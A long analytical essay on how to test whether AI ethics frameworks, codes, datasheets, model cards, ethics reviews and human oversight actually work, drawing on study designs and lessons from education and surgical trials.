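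This approach helped staff decide whether the rules covered a given project, but it made a full inventory of AI systems difficult. The auditors therefore relied on business areas to identify projects for close examination, and those areas could have put forward their best-run work.

AstraZeneca spent more than six months formulating its principles and another year embedding them in the company. Even during the audit, parts of the company had not heard of the document that turned the principles into specific requirements. But one employee said that working with the ethics team "pushed me to think about my project in different ways".

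Such observations are good evidence about whether a large company can carry out an ethics audit and where it will have difficulty. They also reveal some compliance failures that a survey of executives might miss. But they cannot show whether the principles or the audit made AstraZeneca's AI safer or fairer. The auditors checked processes and people, and did not examine the code or outputs of any AI system. The study also had no comparison group, although the slow roll-out might have let researchers compare projects in parts of the company that received the rules earlier and later.

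The terms of access show how a company can manage the risk of being studied. The researchers signed a confidentiality agreement with the audit firm and did not name it. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, and access came through that relationship. The university administered the money, and Mökander and Floridi describe the research as academically independent. Three AstraZeneca employees who had helped shape its AI governance then co-wrote *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), which draws on two years of observation. Insiders can explain decisions that an outsider would misread, but they also have a stake in what the paper concludes.

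Mökander and Floridi concluded that the main difficulties large companies face in an ethics audit are familiar management problems, such as keeping standards consistent across independent business areas and measuring actual outcomes. Even a company that opens its framework to testing may therefore have no outcome data to show.

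## What makes a test hard to run, and the designs that could work

Researchers who gain access to a company still need an outcome to measure and something to compare it with. Both are hard to find for AI, and some of the difficulties would remain even if every company cooperated. Researchers in other fields have faced most of these difficulties and have usually settled for a narrower test.

### Outcomes that people dispute

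Suppose a bank adopts a fairness policy for its lending model, and 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, compared with 40 of 100 in another. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people and reject no creditworthy applicant. But the second group's approval rate would be two-thirds of the first group's, and a common rule of thumb requires at least 80 percent. To meet the rule, the bank would have to lend to eight people in the second group who would default, or refuse ten in the first who would repay. If the policy led the bank to refuse those ten, it would succeed if an evaluator compared approval rates and fail if the evaluator counted wrongful rejections.

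*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of how well AI systems live up to ethical principles from 257 computing papers. It sorted the measures using safety engineering's distinction between attributes, hazards and harms. An attribute is an observable property, such as how a model's approvals divide between groups. A hazard is an attribute outside its safe range, such as one group systematically getting fewer approvals. A harm is what a person then experiences, such as losing the chance to buy a house.

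Only 213 of the measures (26.9 percent) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. For the rest, an evaluator would have to decide how much change counts as success. Rismani and colleagues also found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of a single component, such as a model or a dataset, to a harm users experienced. An evaluator could use existing measures to test whether a company's policy makes its chatbot produce less offensive text, but would have to assume that users are better off as a result. Most of the papers date from 2017 to 2023, so newer measures may do better.

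Berman and colleagues add that researchers on responsible AI also have not agreed on how to measure better practice or what a control group should look like. Even if they agreed on a measure, such as a fairness score, engineers whose managers track it could learn to raise the score without making their systems fairer. Critics of school testing make a similar complaint, that scores can reflect skill at taking tests instead of learning.

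### Rare harms and few developers

When a harm is rare, researchers have to observe many companies, or a few companies for a very long time, before they can tell a real improvement from luck. McGill University's *Sample Size Rates*, a set of teaching notes, gives a formula for comparing two rates, taken from a handbook on field trials against tropical diseases. For companies, it becomes:

firm-years per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (a − b)² = 7.84(a + b) / (a − b)²

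Here a is the average number of incidents per company per year without the framework, and b is the number with it. A firm-year is one company observed for one year, so 50 companies observed for two years give 100 firm-years. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if the framework has no effect, the study has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding one. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so if the true rates are a and b, the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

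Take customer-service chatbots that leak private data at a rate of one leak per ten companies a year, and a framework that halves the rate:

7.84 × (0.10 + 0.05) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 470

The study would need about 470 firm-years with the framework and another 470 without it. The table repeats the calculation for other rates. Its last column assumes 20 frontier developers, a generous count, and that half of them adopt the framework.

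| Yearly rate without the framework | Yearly rate with it | Firm-years per group | Years needed with 10 developers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 470 | 47 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 14,900 | 1,490 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 4,700 | 470 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 47,000 | 4,700 |

Incident counts alone can't show whether frontier developers' safety policies work unless incidents are common or the policies have a very large effect. These policies address catastrophes such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, and no one would want to wait for enough of those to count. Counting conversations instead of companies doesn't solve the problem if each policy covers a whole company. Each group of ten developers may handle billions of conversations, but the study still compares ten companies with ten others.

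There are far more ordinary companies. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of American businesses were using AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The country has roughly six million businesses with employees, so about a million of them use AI. A one-year study of the case in the third row would need about 9,400 companies, less than 1 percent of that million.

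The difficulty there is recruiting the companies and getting them all to record incidents the same way. Many would also have almost nothing to record, since a small shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements is unlikely to harm anyone with it. Larger firms are a better place to look because they are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, or 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees.

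The formula is also optimistic because it treats incidents as independent. One faulty hiring model from a popular supplier could affect hundreds of employers in the same week. Researchers who counted each employer as a separate incident would be much too confident in their result.

### Adopters that differ and frameworks that change

Hospitals with their own data scientists are probably more likely to set up a committee to review AI tools. Those data scientists would catch some faulty tools without a committee, so simply comparing hospitals with and without committees would make the committees look more effective than they are.

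The timing of a framework's adoption can also mislead. A retailer might create an AI review board after its chatbot leaked customers' data three times in a year. If that year was unusually bad, the next would probably have fewer leaks with or without the board. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can make any framework that companies adopt in response to a scandal look more effective than it is.

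The framework may also change during the study. A study that followed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy through 2026 would have covered at least four versions. Berman and colleagues point out that experiments usually assume a fixed intervention, but many responsible AI tools are software that developers keep updating. They don't accept this as a reason to give up on experiments. Education researchers run trials even though pupils switch classes, governments rewrite standards and teachers go on strike.

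A change during a study weakens the comparison less if it affects both groups than if it affects only the framework being tested. If a supplier updates a diagnostic model halfway through a hospital trial, hospitals with and without a review committee get the same update and can still be compared. If a company rewrites its policy during the study, evaluators can test a part that stays the same, such as a rule that a second team must check the safety tests before each release. They can also evaluate the policy and its revisions together, though they will learn little about any one version.

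### Rules that raise the count of incidents

The number of recorded incidents depends on how many happen and on what share of them people report. The EU's AI Act will require companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Suppose that errors by software that prioritises emergency patients seriously harm 100 people a year, and that hospitals and suppliers report 20 percent of cases. The new rules cut the number harmed to 70 but raise the reporting rate to 60 percent:

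- Before the rules: 100 × 0.20 = 20 recorded incidents
- After the rules: 70 × 0.60 = 42 recorded incidents

Harm has fallen by 30 percent, but the official count of AI incidents has more than doubled, so a newspaper could truthfully report that incidents had risen sharply under the new law.

Something similar has already happened to statistics on AI use. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9 percent of American firms reported using AI in mid-2025. In November the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function. By December the share was at least 17 percent. Poleg's *Firms using AI* charts the series with a break where the question changed and warns against reading the jump as pure growth.

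Evaluators can avoid the problem if every organisation is first required to report, and reporting has levelled off before some of them adopt the rest of the framework. They can also ignore reports and examine a random sample of cases. In the emergency-room example, doctors would re-examine several hundred of the software's decisions from each period, whether or not anyone had complained. This costs more than counting reports, but the result doesn't depend on people's willingness to report.

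### Randomising teams within a company

A large company has many product teams, even if it has few rivals. It could use a lottery to decide which teams must follow a new review procedure this year and which carry on as before. The lottery would prevent self-selection, and a new model or a change of management would affect both groups.

The teams would rarely cause a recorded harm in one year, so the evaluator would measure something more frequent, such as whether a team changes its product because of an ethical concern. If this happens in 20 percent of projects without the procedure and 40 percent with it, the required number of projects per group is:

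7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

A big technology company might start 156 suitable projects in a year. The test would need more projects if each team ran several, because projects from the same team tend to turn out alike.

Companies could also test parts of a framework separately. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Changing how we think about ‘what works’* explains that evaluators usually test a teaching programme as a package, which makes it hard to know which parts contribute to its effect. An AI policy that combines staff training with a review board has the same problem. A company could hold two lotteries to decide which teams get the training and which get the board. A quarter of the teams would get both, a quarter neither, and the rest only one, so every team would help evaluate both parts.

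However, engineers talk to one another, and a team in the comparison group may copy a useful checklist from a team that is using it. That would make the checklist look less effective than it is. The result would also apply to only one company, perhaps an unusually conscientious one, and the company could decide not to publish it.

### Staggered introduction and comparisons between places

Organisations that intend to give a framework to everyone, and would object to leaving half their staff out, can still introduce it in random order. A health service with 40 hospitals might require ten more to set up AI review committees each quarter, in an order decided by lottery. Each quarter until the last group starts, evaluators could compare hospitals that have a committee with those still waiting. Researchers have tested surgical checklists this way.

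Staggering the start dates adds little burden when a roll-out is going to be slow anyway, as it was at AstraZeneca. It works badly for effects that take a long time to appear, because no hospitals are left for comparison once the last one has started. Hospitals that know their start date may also begin early.

Laws sometimes create a staggered introduction by accident. Under the EU's revised timetable, stand-alone high-risk systems must comply eight months before AI safety components in products. But software for sorting job applications has little in common with a safety component in a lift, and eight months is a short time in which to compare them. The timetable would have been more useful for evaluation if lawmakers had set different dates for similar systems.

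A law that covers one place and not another allows a difference-in-differences comparison, the subtraction used earlier for the lender's datasheets. If one American state required landlords to check tenant-screening software for errors and a neighbouring state didn't, evaluators could compare how much wrongful refusals of tenants fell in each. The comparison assumes that refusals would have changed by the same amount in both states without the law. Evaluators can't observe that, but it would be more believable if refusals had moved in parallel for five years before the law.

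This design can understate the effect of a law on AI products, because a screening company may find it easier to fix its software nationwide than to sell a separate version in one state. Refusals would then fall in both states, and the estimated effect could be close to zero even though the law had worked well. With only two states, evaluators also can't separate the law's effect from that of anything else that happened in one of them, such as a fall in rents, so several adopting states would be much better than one.

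### Measuring earlier steps and planting faults

An evaluator who can't wait for outcomes can measure the steps that should lead to them. For example, frontier developers respond to failed safety tests more often than to disasters, so an evaluator could record whether a developer delays the release, repairs the model or changes the test each time a model fails.

Following the steps can also show how large an effect to expect. Suppose staff complete a datasheet for 90 percent of unsuitable datasets, modelling teams read 30 percent of those datasheets, and a team that reads one drops the dataset 20 percent of the time:

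0.90 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 5.4 percent

The template would prevent the use of about one in 19 unsuitable datasets. A study of rejected borrowers would be very unlikely to detect an effect that small, and the company would do better to find out why so few people read the datasheets.

Planted-fault tests examine a review process directly. An outside team takes ordinary project files and inserts known faults into some of them. It might mislabel part of the training data for one group of patients, or let test cases leak into the training set, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. Reviewers then assess the files, some with a new checklist and some without. To detect a rise from 50 to 75 percent in the share of faults caught, the test would need about 55 faulty files per group, by the same calculation as for product teams, and more if the same few reviewers each assessed many files.

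This design avoids several obstacles. Everyone can agree beforehand that the planted problems are faults, and the evaluator decides how common they are. The test needs no record of past incidents and could be finished in weeks. The files must also include sound projects, because otherwise reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

The main weakness of a planted-fault test is that the evaluator can plant only problems someone has already thought of. Reviewers may also be more alert when they know a test is under way, so a company would get a better estimate by mixing the faulty files into normal work and removing them before release. Even if a review board spots a fault, the product's managers may ignore it. A planted-fault test can therefore give stronger evidence that a process fails than that it makes products safer.

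### What education built

Education had many of the same problems, including disputed outcomes and schools that choose their own programmes. The United States responded by creating the Institute of Education Sciences, which paid for large randomised trials, and the What Works Clearinghouse, which checked studies against published standards. The Clearinghouse took shape within the institute in 2002 (Nelson, 2021, *Is What Works Working?*).

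The Education Endowment Foundation has funded trials in England since 2012. Before then, trials were almost unheard of in British education research, according to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*. In 2012 only 3 percent of articles in the eight main mathematics education journals reported one. By 2019 the foundation had paid for more than 160 trials.

It is less clear how much anyone learned from them. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) examined 141 trials, with 1,222,024 pupils, funded by the foundation or an American government body. Both funders required independent evaluators to register their plans in advance, and published every result. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, which would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

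The estimates were also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with a trial's data, was on average 0.30 standard deviations wide. A trial with an average result would therefore be compatible with anything from slight harm (−0.09) to a benefit of 0.21, nearly as much as pupils gain in reading in a year at age 10 or 11. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis classed 40 percent of the trials as uninformative, meaning that the results fitted an effective programme and an ineffective one about equally well. Another 38 percent gave at least moderate evidence of no effect, and 23 percent at least moderate evidence of a benefit.

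These were not small or cheap studies. The median trial had 2,386 pupils, and the English ones cost about £500,000 each. Detecting an effect of 0.04 would take nearly 20,000 pupils even in the simplest design:

4 × 7.84 / 0.04² = 19,600

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis suggest three possible causes: unreliable earlier research, badly designed or implemented programmes, and trials that could not detect real but small effects. If the trials were too insensitive, it would help to measure an outcome that the programme affects more directly. In one trial in England, evaluators judged a scheme that paid pupils to work harder by their national examination marks. They could have measured motivation instead and relied on existing evidence that motivated pupils learn more.

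The same advice applies to AI, but with less support. An ethics course for engineers is more likely to detectably change how many data problems they notice than how many discrimination complaints their company receives. However, Rismani and colleagues' findings suggest that researchers have not yet established the links from such intermediate measures to harm, so a course that helped engineers notice more problems might still not reduce complaints.

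*The most important lesson from 20 years of federally funded educational RCTs* (Tyler and Drew, 2026) reports that some education researchers call the Clearinghouse the "Nothing Works Clearinghouse" because it rates the effects of most programmes as uncertain. The nickname is a little unfair, since schools benefit from learning that a popular programme does nothing, as long as the trial was precise enough to show it. An AI clearinghouse would probably also publish many disappointing results, and its funders should expect that.

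They should also plan for its survival. In 2025 the US Department of Education cut the institute's staff by about 90 percent and ended 108 of its contracts, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Institute of Education Sciences* (December 2026). Sources told Education Week that the cuts included the Clearinghouse (*Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts*, 2025). The institute has since rehired a few people, and Congress spared its budget from significant cuts, according to Mahnken's *A Year After Deep Cuts* (2026).

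A government adviser then proposed that the Clearinghouse stop reviewing individual studies, a process that can take up to three years, and publish only practical guides, according to The EDU Ledger's *Federal education research agency has lost touch with classrooms internal report warns*. An AI tool might no longer exist by the time such a review is finished. Education has spent two decades building institutions for testing, yet the adviser's report, published by the Institute of Education Sciences (2026), also passes on complaints that a flood of new classroom tools, most of them using AI, remains largely unevaluated.

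### Difficulty or lack of incentive

Difficulty does not seem to be the main reason for the shortage of tests, because even the easy ones are uncommon. A laboratory experiment on an ethics checklist avoids nearly every obstacle above. Researchers can choose the faults, assign the checklist at random and finish before anyone revises it, and they don't need company records. Berman and colleagues' review had no category for such experiments, and few studies resemble Boyd's work with datasheets.

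Many of the evaluators in their sample had already recruited participants, prepared a task and watched people use the tool. Some could have given the tool to only half the participants and compared what each group found. They seldom did, which suggests that the choice of design depended more on what researchers wanted or thought they needed to show than on what was possible.

This argument has limits. A usability study can be informative with a dozen participants, but the calculation for planted faults suggests that an experiment needs about 110, and AI engineers are hard to recruit. Even an easy test may cost several times as much as the study researchers chose. Some researchers may also have skipped experiments because laboratory results are weak evidence about companies, although they accepted equally artificial settings for usability studies. Berman and colleagues' sample was not random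 and ends in 2022, so it can't establish how rare experiments are today.

A second piece of evidence comes from education, where trials became common in England around 2012 once a funder paid for them, although classrooms had not become much easier to study. Funding seems to have determined whether researchers ran trials, while the difficulty of studying classrooms seems to have determined how much they learned. The parallel is imperfect because English schools already had national examinations, which gave researchers an outcome measure for every pupil. A funder of AI trials would have to pay for measurement too, so it would probably get fewer trials for the same money.

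The main reason tests are missing probably differs between frameworks. For checklists, documentation templates and training courses, weak incentives and lack of money explain the missing tests better than difficulty does, because affordable designs exist. For frontier developers' safety policies, a conventional trial that measured incidents would take decades or centuries, so no incentive could produce one. But a developer could plant faults in its own release reviews within weeks and publish the results, even though disasters are rare.

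## Experiments on ethics codes, documentation and checklists

A few researchers have tested codes, documents and procedures in the kind of affordable experiments that most evaluators skipped. They rarely tracked participants back at work, so most of their results concern an early step towards a change in practice. Researchers in surgery have gone further by counting deaths before and after hospitals adopted a checklist, though they disagree about how to interpret the counts.

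### The ACM code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer and said what they would do in 11 situations. In one, they could copy the company's data to a personal drive and work from home, stay late at the office, or answer that they were unsure.

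The researchers told 78 randomly chosen participants that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other 90 only that the company had strong ethical standards. The groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the 11 situations, among either students or professionals. In the situation about copying data, 84 percent of professionals chose to stay late whether or not they had seen the code.

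A code can do little to improve people's answers when so many already choose the cautious option. McNamara and colleagues mostly picked situations that had divided a pilot group, but kept this one because it resembled a real dispute between Waymo and Uber.

The study could also have missed a moderate effect. By the calculation used earlier for product teams, a study with about 50 professionals per group can reliably detect only a large shift, such as from 50 to 76 percent choosing an option. Detecting a shift from 50 to 60 percent would take about 380 people per group. Among students and professionals combined, 42 percent of those without the code and 56 percent of those with it chose the same option in a situation about collecting user data. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from −1 to 29 percentage points. Because this situation was picked out afterwards, it shouldn't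 be taken as evidence that the code worked, but the interval shows roughly how much uncertainty the study left.

Another limitation is that the comparison group had also just heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the ACM's text adds to a general reminder. The experiment also measured intentions in hypothetical situations, which McNamara and colleagues chose partly because people in early interviews were reluctant to discuss their own ethical decisions.

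In some ways, though, the test conditions favored the code, because participants had just read it and faced no deadline or impatient manager. If a code doesn't change answers under those conditions, showing it to busy engineers is unlikely to do much. The result is fairly good evidence against a large effect from brief exposure, but it provides little evidence about other ways a code could work, such as giving an employee grounds to refuse an order.

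*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI guidelines, overstated the experiment's result by saying that the effectiveness of codes "is almost zero" and that they do not change professionals' behaviour. McNamara and colleagues tested only one code and did not observe anyone's behaviour. They reported no evidence that the code had an influence, and said that a larger sample might produce significant results.

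No direct replication of the ACM experiment seems to have appeared. The evidence on ethics codes in general is mixed. The ACM experiment was a loose replication of a 1998 study of business students by Cleek and Leonard, which also found no significant effect. But McNamara and colleagues cite six other studies, mostly of business ethics, that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present.

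A procedure may influence developers more than a written code does. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, had developers use RESOLVEDD, a step-by-step method from business ethics. They report that it prompted ethical consideration and made developers display more responsibility, even though they had not chosen to use it. This finding is encouraging for compulsory procedures, but developers can show more responsibility without building a safer product.

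Developers now write ethical rules for software agents too. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) studied 40,079 files of instructions for how AI coding agents should behave in a project. They sorted a sample of the ethical rules into 30 categories and found that the rules mainly concern the people who develop and maintain the software, whereas public ethics frameworks are meant to protect society and end users. Researchers still haven't tested whether the agents follow the rules. This should be much easier to test than the ACM code was, since a researcher could give the same agent thousands of tasks with and without a rule and inspect the code it wrote.

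### Datasheets and the problems engineers notice

Boyd tested whether a completed datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems in data they have not seen before. She gave 23 machine learning engineers and students a task with several problems built in. In the task, a chain of jewellery shops wanted a system that would detect faces, recognise repeat offenders and eventually predict suspicious behaviour. Boyd deliberately skewed the 171 training photographs so that about 71 percent showed men and 89 percent showed white people. The people in the photographs may not have agreed to this use.

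Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 participants chosen at random. All the participants worked on their own computers for about 25 minutes, thinking aloud. She then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues. The table shows when each person first mentioned an ethical issue.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
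|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the ethics question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the ethics question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Unprompted mentions matter most, because nobody at work is likely to interrupt an engineer with an interview about ethics. On that measure the datasheet group did better, by 64 percent to 33 percent. But the groups were tiny. If datasheets had no effect at all, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15 percent of the time:

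(163,350 + 36,300 + 3,630 + 132 + 1) / 1,352,078 ≈ 0.15

The denominator is the number of ways to choose 11 of the 23 people for the datasheet group. The numerator is the number of those choices that include at least seven of the 11 people who spoke up unprompted.

How participants used the document is more persuasive than the totals. Ten of the 11 opened it without encouragement, although three first complained about its length and looked at something else. Four mentioned their first issue while reading it. One, who had joked through most of the text, said "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" on reading that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs.

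Four participants suggested replacing the dataset, and all four had a datasheet. This is the closest the experiment came to a change in practice. However, replacing the dataset was one of many suggestions Boyd could have compared after the fact, and none of the four had to persuade a manager to pay for new data.

The conditions favoured the datasheet. Boyd filled it in herself and openly acknowledged in it that the photographs were mostly of white men. The compliance check of Hugging Face's dataset cards found that real datasheets often include little about such limitations. She also coded the transcripts alongside screen recordings that showed who had a datasheet, and found it hard to decide exactly when some people had recognised a problem. The study took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias may have been on participants' minds anyway.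 That would have affected both groups, and may have made the difference between them smaller than at other times.

The experiment tested whether reading a document leads people to notice a problem. It suggests that an honest datasheet can help, but a larger trial would have to confirm this.

### Model cards and downloads

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) tested documentation in ordinary use by adding detailed model cards to 42 popular models on Hugging Face in November 2022. The models previously had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked for Hugging Face, wrote the new cards, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers then measured how average weekly downloads changed between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and compared this with the change for 92 similar models whose cards they had not altered.

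They added the cards in two batches a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.6 to 47.5, while the comparison models showed no significant change. The 26 models in the first batch gained 2.2 percent and their comparison group gained 2.4 percent, so the estimated effect was slightly below zero:

2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2 percentage points

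Chance explains the difference between the batches at least as well as the Thanksgiving holiday, which Liang and colleagues suggest may have hidden an effect in the first batch. The holiday explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both batches, and would have affected the comparison models too. Chance could have raised the second result as easily as it lowered the first. The researchers recommend larger, randomised studies.

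Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that model cards make AI safer. A card is partly a warning, and a good warning should deter some people. Suppose a model gets 100 downloads a week, 20 of them from clinics that want to diagnose patients with it, which it cannot do reliably. After a new card includes this warning, downloads rise to 129. That total could include about 26 downloads from clinics, if the card attracts all users in equal proportion and nobody heeds the warning, or only five, if it deters 15 clinics and attracts 44 more suitable users.

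Berman and colleagues cite reduced misuse of data as an example of an effect of documentation worth measuring. For model cards, the equivalent would be the share of users who apply a model to a task it is unsuitable for. Researchers could survey a sample of users or look for public applications built on the model. Downloads happen before the model is used. They can show that a card helps people find or trust a model, which may benefit its developer even if the trust is unjustified.

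The experiment also used much better cards than most developers write. The added cards averaged 597 words, compared with 191 across the 32,111 cards that Liang and colleagues analysed. Only 17.4 percent of the cards they analysed had a limitations section, while 74.3 percent described the training. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) later checked 100 cards and found a similar imbalance. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but about 80 percent did not cover interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why the model produces its outputs.

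Models with model cards made up 42.8 percent of the models on Hugging Face in October 2022 and received 90.5 percent of downloads. This is not evidence that cards increase downloads, because the popularity may have come first. Developers have more reason to document a model that many people already use.

### Ethics review at Stanford and NeurIPS

A condition on funding is harder for researchers to ignore than a datasheet is for engineers. Under Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, first tried with a large AI grant programme, applicants receive no money until they have completed the review. They describe the risks their project poses to society and say how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines then discusses the statement with them and may ask for changes.

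In 2021, Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the scheme, reported on its first year. They surveyed and interviewed researchers who had gone through the review. All were willing to submit future projects to it, and 58 percent felt that it had influenced the design of their research, though the confidence interval for that figure was wide (40 to 77 percent).

The survey asked about changes in practice, which are closer to real outcomes than noticing a problem in an exercise. But it had no comparison group and relied on researchers' accounts of their own work. Researchers could say that the review had influenced them whether they had rewritten one paragraph or abandoned a dangerous dataset. Stanford could get stronger evidence by asking independent experts to compare proposals from before and after review, without telling them which version was which. It could also compare the finished projects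 with those from a similar grant programme that had no review.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, intervened much later in the research process. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms and benefits. It replaced the requirement with a checklist the following year.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed 300 of the statements to see which consequences researchers discussed and how they wrote about them. Ashurst and colleagues compiled the statements from all the 2020 papers and examined how willingness to discuss harms varied with the subject, the country and the type of institution. Both studies are useful checks on how authors complied with the rule, but they can't show whether it led anyone to do different research.

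Most authors wrote their statements after finishing the work. The requirement could still have affected what they studied next, or whether they released their code. Testing this would require following their later projects and comparing them with those of similar researchers who had published at a conference without the requirement. NeurIPS made such a comparison harder by applying the requirement to everyone at once and dropping it after a year.

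### Impact assessments and stories of harm

One result of the ACM experiment suggested that knowing about a past scandal might influence engineers more than a code. One of its situations resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected a test. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would build such software, while the other students were significantly more willing to. McNamara and colleagues had not controlled who knew the story, so students who followed the news may already have been more careful. The researchers still suggested helping developers see parallels between their own decisions and infamous cases.

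Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, tested a similar idea with an impact assessment, a form on which staff describe whom a system could harm and how. They first observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce such procedures. Many data scientists ignored the forms. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a design template and filled in only the part about data sources, which helped with her immediate task. A team completed its assessments afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied.

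For their experiment, Nahar and colleagues wanted practitioners without a strong interest in responsible AI, who seldom volunteer for studies of AI ethics. They advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general, received 291 responses and screened out people with such an interest. Twenty-nine practitioners provided usable data. Each applied two fairness sections of Microsoft's impact assessment template to their own project.

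Everyone completed the first section without help. For the second, the researchers gave each participant two stories about how their own system might cause harm, and randomly assigned which kind they saw. Some got plain stories that a language model had written from a single instruction. Others got what the researchers call sticky stories, designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

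People who saw sticky stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as people who saw plain ones, and named five times as many new categories of harm. These differences are large for a study with roughly 15 people in each group, and random assignment makes it likely that the stories caused them. But a large ratio can reflect a small absolute difference when the starting point is low. For example, if people who saw plain stories added 0.2 new categories on average, five times as many would be one category.

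The experiment shows that the content of an assessment can change how hard people think about it. It did not test the template itself, because everyone used it. It also does not show reliably whether any story is better than none, because the section without stories always came first and people may have been more practised or more tired by the second. To learn how participants behaved later, Nahar and colleagues relied on a survey two months afterwards, which they considered insufficient to measure long-term change.

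Listing more harms on a form is also not necessarily better. Before the experiment, the researchers had a language model rate 240 stories. It rated the sticky stories as relevant 89 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the plain ones. The researchers also noted that some of the sticky stories were overly dramatic. A team that worries about far-fetched harms could have less time for likely ones. A further test could ask independent experts to rate the harms that participants listed. It could also include the participants' colleagues, as *AI LEGO* (2025) did by having product managers and designers look for harms in a plan that a developer had drafted.

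### Human oversight in hiring and lending

The strongest experiment of this kind tested human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, partly to reduce risks to fundamental rights such as protection from discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues examined whether people who can overrule a discriminatory AI system prevent the discrimination. Most of the researchers worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

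The researchers began with 528 people in Italy and Germany, who acted as applicants. The applicants added numbers for five minutes and played a trust game, in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

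In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals then each chose between two applicants 12 times. The researchers assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from the fair AI and 477 to receive advice from the generic one. They told the group with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants could always reject the advice, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

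The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Their oversight did not prevent discriminatory choices, so the warning and the power to override the AI were apparently not enough. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some participants overrode the fair AI in favour of people they already preferred.

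Unlike the studies of codes and datasheets, this experiment measured who got the job or loan, though the sums were small, with applicants receiving about €5.80 on average. The experiment was large, and Gaudeul and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data. It is good evidence that a right to override is a weak safeguard by itself.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the AI Act as a whole. Participants made 12 quick choices online, without training, colleagues or anyone checking for patterns in their decisions. In later interviews and workshops, some asked for clearer guidance on when to reject a recommendation, which an employer could provide. They also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. The experiment's payments may also have led participants to give fairness less weight. The generic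 hiring model was right about 91 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the fair one, so a participant who cared mainly about money had little reason to distrust the generic model.

EU Policy Lab (2025), summarizing the study for policymakers, concluded that oversight alone is insufficient and may perpetuate discrimination. The first claim follows from the results. Judging how much difference oversight made would require comparing the professionals' choices with those the generic AI would have made by itself, since the professionals could have corrected some of its bias and still left a good deal. A next experiment could give some overseers clear rules for overriding the AI, or show them their own record of decisions by gender and nationality, and test whether they did better.

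### The surgical safety checklist

People who promote AI checklists often point to surgery. Surgical teams go through the World Health Organization's 19-item safety checklist aloud at three points, confirming details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths had fallen by nearly half after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths at 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada. In 2015, Haugen and colleagues reported a trial in Norway that randomized the order in which surgical departments started using the checklist.

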